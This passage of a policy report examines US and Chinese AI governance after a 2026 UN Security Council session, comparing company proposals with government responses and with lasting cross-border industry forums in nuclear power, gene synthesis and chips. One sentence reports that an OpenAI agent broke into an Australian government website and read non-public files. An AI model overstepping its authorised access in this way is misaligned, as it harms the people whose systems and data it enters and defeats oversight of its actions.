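The Americans left out some of their more divisive ideas. Amodei told the Council that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone". He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman planned to ask for benchmarks that measure what models can do and how well companies' safeguards work. China Daily would have had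 much less to attack if Amodei had opened with this list on 12 September and left out the chips.

The American envoy, Michael Kratsios, disagreed with the American companies more than the Chinese envoy, Fu Cong, did. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Council, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and use international bodies to share best practice. Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

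The table compares the companies' main requests with what the two governments said at the Council and around the Trump–Xi summit the next day.

| What company heads asked for | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Rejected it | Criticised the American campaign as fear-mongering | No agreement |
| Common testing standards | Preferred sharing best practice | Supported stronger regulation and cooperation | Testing became a possible topic for the official dialogue |
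| International reporting of serious incidents | Proposed notification between the two governments | Supported emergency response mechanisms | Agreement to set up a channel between the two countries |

Fu's speech did not commit China to accept foreign evaluators or slow its own developers. Supporting global rules is also easier when the other great power is certain to block them. Still, an American company that wanted an international testing standard could have found more support in the Chinese envoy's speech than in its own government's.

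### Which parts failed, and why

The call for embedded evaluators is probably the clearest example of what was lost by leaving Chinese companies out. Weeks of private talks among the American companies helped OpenAI copy Anthropic's commitment within hours. There is no public sign that Amodei discussed the plan with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot first, or that any of them has matched the commitment. The Chinese companies might have wanted evaluators from a Chinese organisation instead of METR, and they would have needed to know what Beijing would allow. Companies could have begun to discuss these practical questions before anyone published an essay.

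Consultation could also have improved the wording. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that nobody should expect China to join talks after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He suggested starting from what both countries stood to lose, as the nuclear arms talks had done. But even with better wording, a Chinese developer would have been foolish to endorse a request for tighter controls on its own chips.

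The pace limit, by contrast, failed because Trump opposed it and American companies could not safely agree on one among themselves without the government's help. An advance agreement with every leading Chinese developer would not have changed that. Beijing's position was less certain, but Chinese companies could hardly have promised a slowdown while their government put innovation first and considered the proposal an American trick. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries still lacked basic agreement on which models to test and how, so even willing leaders would have struggled to define a pace limit by 24 September.

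Some of Amodei's ideas gained more support once they no longer involved slowing AI development. On 29 September, 15 days after calling himself the only guardrail America needed, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Zuckerberg signed despite having rejected industry-wide coordination, and Huang signed too.

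The accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. It leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is decent evidence that companies can influence a reluctant government when they ask for checks that the government can present as its own idea. All six signatories were American, and at the signing Trump again described AI as a race with one winner.

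The incident channel was the only part of the companies' agenda that the American and Chinese governments both accepted. The companies deserve limited credit for it, because Bessent had already spoken of a protocol in May and the United States proposed the channel three days before Altman and Amodei addressed the Council. The companies may have influenced the outcome mainly through the incidents themselves, since the Hugging Face break-in gave officials a concrete example of what such a channel might be for.

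The channel is also much narrower than the system the companies requested. Amodei and Altman wanted international reporting, but the channel would connect only two governments and cover only incidents that threaten national security. As the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files, an incident that a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have reported to Australia.

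## What have industry forums between rival countries achieved in other fields?

Companies in other industries have kept talking to their counterparts in rival countries for decades. Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War have reviewed one another's plants since 1992. American and Chinese makers of synthetic DNA screen orders under a common protocol, and chip companies from the two countries still meet every year despite export controls. The nuclear forum probably has the frankest exchanges, and the chip forum has the clearest record of turning companies' proposals into international rules, though none of the three closely matches AI.

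### Nuclear power

The Cold War still divided the nuclear industry when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. In World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*, Ingemar Engkvist, a former head of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), said Soviet plants had had basically no international oversight. On 15 May 1989, 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants in 31 countries met in Moscow to sign WANO's charter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that they wanted to exchange information faster, share a database, put plant staff in direct contact and improve the industry's public image.

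After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators set up an institute whose teams visited plants and graded them. The operators who went to Moscow could therefore copy a working example.

All commercial nuclear operators now belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors. It has a head office in London, regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a newer branch in Shanghai. Members report events such as component failures to a database that every other member can read. But peer reviews are their main way of sharing expertise, according to World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

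For a peer review, WANO sends an international team of 15 to 20 people to a plant for two or three weeks. They compare every aspect of the plant's safety with the best practice in the industry, not with national law. The team then reports where the plant falls short and what it should work on over the next few years, and WANO later checks whether the plant has an effective plan. The first review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992. Teams also review the companies that own the plants, whose head offices decide budgets and staffing.

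The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) used to review each plant every four years and follow up after two. Members decided this was too slow to show whether their plans were working, so WANO began to monitor performance more closely and give feedback roughly every quarter. If a plant has a long-standing problem, WANO asks the other members who has tackled it before, what worked and what failed.

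Operators accept all this mainly because one company's accident can ruin everyone's business. Engkvist described them as "hostages of each other". He was working for a utility that was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of its German reactors when the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan changed its plans overnight.

Confidentiality also helps. Engkvist said plants would be less open about their weaknesses if the public or the regulator might hear of them. In June 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, said that it should publish the reviews, but his colleague Jacques Regaldo replied that this would not happen soon, because people "say things differently when they know what they say is public", according to NS Energy. Regaldo also declined to share the results of a review of WANO's own offices.

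Members still feel some pressure to improve because, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International, WANO gives each chief executive a number ranking the company's performance after a review. A bad number is harder for a manager to explain away than a long list of recommendations.

Researchers find it hard to measure how much safer the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has made nuclear power. Its peer review reports are secret, and every commercial operator is a member, so there are no outsiders for comparison. Regulation and equipment have also changed since WANO was founded in 1989. The Fukushima accident is evidence that peer review has limits, because the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was a WANO member.

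After the Fukushima accident, a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries looked for weaknesses both in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) and in its members' plants. WANO then gave its members 12 projects on subjects including severe accidents, fuel storage and early notification of events. Operators had founded WANO 22 years earlier partly to exchange information faster, but early notification still needed improvement.

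WANO's methods have also spread unevenly. *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) compared how Japan, China and South Korea had adopted WANO's practices for training staff and learning from past events. It found that the three countries' practices were still difficult to harmonise, even though WANO's routines were meant to work anywhere.

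The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has stayed in contact with members on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, kept in regular touch with both countries' operators about Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear plant in the battle zone. WANO's staff could not travel to Ukraine, so they supported the Ukrainian operator mostly online. But WANO could not negotiate with governments to protect the plant, and relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, to do that.

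The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is strong evidence that technical contact can outlast a political break, but much weaker evidence that dialogue between companies produces international rules. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl and more than two years before WANO existed.

AI differs from nuclear power most in how companies compete. Some nuclear operators share a market, as Engkvist acknowledged, but a power station in Japan cannot take customers from one in France, whereas DeepSeek can take customers from Anthropic almost anywhere both offer their models. Visiting engineers also learn little from a plant's valve inspections that would help them sell more electricity, but visitors who spent three weeks with OpenAI's testers would learn a lot about its next model.

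### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The order caused alarm because someone with enough skill might use such pieces to build a dangerous virus.

In November 2009, the five largest suppliers of synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They included Integrated DNA Technologies from the United States, GENEART from Germany, and GenScript, which started in New Jersey and has large operations in Nanjing. The consortium's first link with China was therefore a company already established in both countries, which made it easier to form than a group that would have to include both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

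Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* described the first step of the consortium's protocol, in which a member compares the full sequence of every gene order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one international reference database. Members must also check their customers, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. A 2017 update added a promise not to make any sequence whose best match is the smallpox virus.

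The companies publish the protocol but keep some of the screening material to themselves. Sharing the protocol reveals little of commercial value, since a list of dangerous sequences does not explain how to make DNA cheaply. The companies also had an easier job than AI developers because governments already had lists of regulated pathogens, which the consortium could turn into a database. AI developers have no official list of forbidden abilities to start from. Software can also compare a DNA order with a known sequence, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by searching through a model's parameters.

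The consortium's founders had about 80 percent of the gene synthesis market in 2009, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later gave roughly the same share, although the consortium had kept recruiting and had 23 members by 2022. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gave a more cautious estimate of a majority of the world's capacity. The share does not seem to have grown much with the membership, though these figures are estimates.

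An 80 percent share gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that members stop every dangerous order, non-members stop none, and a criminal picks suppliers at random. One order then has a 20 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of five gets through is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Some non-members probably do screen, and a refused order might lead to a police visit, so the real chances are lower. But a criminal who knows which suppliers do not screen can go straight to one of them.

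Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem. If nine leading developers train their models to refuse requests about bioweapons and a tenth releases an equally capable model without that protection, a criminal can download the tenth.

Membership is not a strong guarantee of good screening either. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, but EBRC found that members did not have to pass another test after that. The workshop report *Testing Sequence Screening* described two sets of test sequences that the consortium gave to new members. One was small, and the other had 1,000 sequences, most of which were not controlled. Neither was meant to be comprehensive, and both were badly out of date.

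The companies consulted the FBI and the US homeland security and state departments for more than three years before the consortium's launch, and also talked to European governments, according to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. AEI found that the protocol closely mirrored the screening guidance that the US health department published in 2010. The department had released a draft of that guidance in the same month that the consortium was launched, so it is hard to say which document influenced the other.

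This looks most like voluntary practice that regulators later adopt, one of the four routes to rules described earlier. But AEI still described screening in the United States as voluntary in February 2026, more than 16 years after the launch. Companies that screened bore a cost that their competitors were free to avoid.

### The World Semiconductor Council

The World Semiconductor Council, the chip industry's forum, grew out of a trade dispute. The United States and Japan had argued over chips for years before they made the 1996 agreement that led to the council, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The World Semiconductor Council* (2016). Its members are industry associations from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Europe, Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) and China, whose association joined in 2007. An association can belong only if its government has removed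 tariffs on chips or committed to do so quickly, according to the US trade representative's page *Semiconductors*.

The council's members are associations, but senior executives lead the delegations. At the June 2026 meeting in Geneva, Lisa Su of AMD led the American delegation, Cliff Hou of TSMC the Taiwanese and Li Wei of China Key System the Chinese, according to the World Semiconductor Council's joint statement (2026). Antitrust lawyers were present throughout.

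The meeting in Qingdao in May 2025 is even more relevant to AI. Nanxiang Chen of the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory chaired it, and an American delegation took part (World Semiconductor Council, 2025). The United States had put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List in December 2022. The listing therefore did not stop American chip companies from attending a meeting chaired by a Yangtze Memory executive, provided that everyone kept to suitable subjects.

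Each year, the council's members approve a joint statement with recommendations, and each association gives it to its own government. All the governments therefore receive the same text, which competing companies have already accepted. Industry representatives then discuss it with officials at the annual Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), which was due to be held in Sapporo in October 2026.

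This process has produced binding rules on tariffs. In GAMS's *Agreement on Duty-Free Treatment of Multi-Chip Integrated Circuits (MCPs)*, governments promised to eliminate their duties on a type of product that combines several chips. The agreement took effect in 2006, before the Chinese association joined the council, so it is not an example of American and Chinese companies making a rule together. It was also easier to reach because almost every chip company gains from lower tariffs.

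The council's work on greenhouse gases is closer to a safety promise. Chipmakers use perfluorocompounds (PFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1999 the council's members agreed to cut these emissions to 10 percent below a base year, usually 1995, by 2010, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2016). They cut them by 32 percent while increasing production, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). Their promise included a number, a baseline and a date, so it was much easier to check than the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Beating the goal by so much also suggests that it was not very demanding.

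Chipmakers report on such promises without revealing individual companies' figures. The council publishes combined emissions figures for its six associations, and five of them have also supplied combined data on workers' health and safety. AI developers could report incidents in the same way, but few companies work at the frontier. If only two companies contributed to a total, each could subtract its own number to work out the other's.

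The council has had less success with subjects on which its members' governments disagree. The council and GAMS have reviewed 42 government support programmes for the chip industry, and the reviews helped fill gaps in what countries reported to the World Trade Organization. Officials began looking at 12 more programmes in 2023, but they disagreed about what counted as a support programme and did not plan a workshop on the subject for 2026. The council said only governments could resolve this disagreement.

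In its 2026 statement, the council asks governments to resolve "trade challenges" and mentions that government policies have made some supply chains more vulnerable, but it does not name export controls. The companies probably kept the council together partly by leaving out the subject that divides them most.

A government can be absent even from a regular meeting between companies and officials. GAMS's *Chairman's Summary* (2015) lists no Chinese delegation at the San Francisco meeting in October 2015, although the companies had met in the Chinese city of Hangzhou that May. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Member Update* reports that Chinese officials did attend the GAMS meeting in Nagoya in October 2022, shortly after Washington announced severe new chip controls.

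### The working group of 2021

A separate attempt at contact between the American and Chinese chip industries achieved far less. In March 2021 the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association announced a working group with its American counterpart, the Semiconductor Industry Association. Zhou reported in *US and China set up semiconductor working group to ease tension* that 10 experts from both sides would meet every six months. According to the Chinese association, they would discuss technology and trade restrictions, work out policy proposals and build "deeper mutual understanding and trust".

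On the day the group was launched, the American association described a much narrower role for it than its counterpart did. It said that the group would share public information about general trade matters and was not about easing export controls.

Analysts were cautious about the semiconductor working group. One said in the South China Morning Post article *US and China semiconductor working group unlikely to ease trade tensions* that the Chinese association had little influence in its own industry. Dale Gai of the research firm Counterpoint said the American association had failed to persuade the Biden administration to relax controls. Even if the group had agreed on proposals, neither association was well placed to get them adopted.

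There is no public sign that the group ever issued a proposal or a joint statement. It may have met privately, but as export controls tightened, the two associations responded separately:

- In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), the American association said it understood the national security goal and asked for targeted rules. The Chinese association opposed the controls and asked Washington to return to the World Semiconductor Council and GAMS, according to Ma (2022), in *Chinese industry association opposes latest US chip restrictions*.
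- In July 2023 the American association urged its government to "refrain from further restrictions" and asked both governments for dialogue, as Verdict reported. The Chinese association supported that call in its own statement, according to Mobile World Live, but also attacked the existing controls.
- In December 2024 the United States added more than 140 Chinese companies to its trade restriction list. The Chinese association said that American chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and advised Chinese buyers to be cautious.

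The July 2023 statements show that the two industries wanted much the same thing. But by December 2024 the Chinese association was discouraging its members from buying products made by the American association's members. Three other Chinese associations published similar warnings on the same day. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024) explains that the Communist Party controls all such bodies, so the statements should be read as the leadership's views. In its statement, the chip association appealed to the council's charter and did not mention the working group.

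The two industries stayed in contact by other means. Asia News Network's *China, US bolster semi-conductor cooperation in high-level talks* (2025) reported that John Neuffer, who heads the American association, met in the United States with a delegation from China's main trade promotion council in December 2025. Representatives of Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries also attended. The participants discussed cooperation and supply chains, but the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no agreement.

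### How AI compares

The table compares the lasting forums with AI on five conditions that might help companies from rival countries work together.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Gene synthesis companies | Chip council | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared accident or fear | Yes, after Chernobyl | Yes, fear of bioterrorism | No, a trade dispute | Partly |
| Harm that falls on the whole industry | Yes | Partly | Partly, through tariffs | Hardly at all so far |
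| Little commercial secrecy in the subject | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for tariffs and emissions | Only for some subjects |
| Government tolerance | Yes | Yes, with active support | Yes | Partly |
| A fixed route to officials | Indirect, through the IAEA | Informal | Yes | No |

AI does not fully meet any of these conditions. The shared fear is growing, and the gene synthesis companies acted before any disaster. A reporter's smallpox order caused no harm but showed what a criminal might do. The Hugging Face break-in could have a similar effect, since it was real and did limited damage. But the people who run the companies have to feel that fear, and there is little public sign that those in China do.

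The most important difference from nuclear power may be that an accident at one AI company can help another. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was excellent publicity for Z.ai, whose model the investigators used. When Washington ordered Anthropic in June to suspend its strongest models, competitors got a chance to win its customers. A nuclear accident, by contrast, can hurt operators elsewhere. After Fukushima, Germany turned against its own reactors, although they had nothing to do with the accident. AI developers would have more reason to help each other if they expected governments to respond to one company's disaster by shutting down everyone's models.

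Even that might not be enough with two rival governments. If an American accident led Washington to restrict American models, Beijing might see a chance to overtake the United States. Chinese developers would then gain from the accident unless it also frightened their own government.

Commercial secrecy is a manageable problem for AI developers if they keep to the safer topics described earlier, such as incident forms and release procedures. But a peer review like WANO's would be very hard to arrange, because the reviewers would see what competitors most want to know.

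It is harder to judge whether the two governments would tolerate talks between companies. Both want an AI dialogue of their own, but China's travel controls and American companies' fear of angering the White House could keep people away from a meeting. The chip council is an encouraging precedent, since its American and Chinese members kept meeting through several rounds of export controls.

However, the council and the other two lasting forums began when tensions were lower. Operators founded WANO as the Cold War was ending. The Chinese chip association joined the council in 2007, and the gene synthesis companies formed their consortium in 2009, well before the technology conflict between the United States and China became severe. The working group of 2021 started during that conflict and apparently achieved nothing. AI developers would start a forum in conditions much more like those of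 2021. Four cases cannot prove that timing matters, and forums that failed quietly are easy to overlook, but it would be unwise to assume that a new AI forum would last as long as the old ones.

US and Chinese AI companies have no fixed joint route to officials. Chinese developers can reach the industry ministry through AIIA, and the heads of American companies can reach the president, but there is no meeting where they can give both governments the same recommendations. The official AI dialogue also has no confirmed place for industry.

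An industry forum that brings recommendations to governments would help most on subjects where the governments were already willing to act. The American and Chinese chip associations had been able to make joint recommendations to officials for 15 years through the World Semiconductor Council and GAMS, the council's annual meeting with governments, but neither body prevented Washington from announcing export controls in October 2022.
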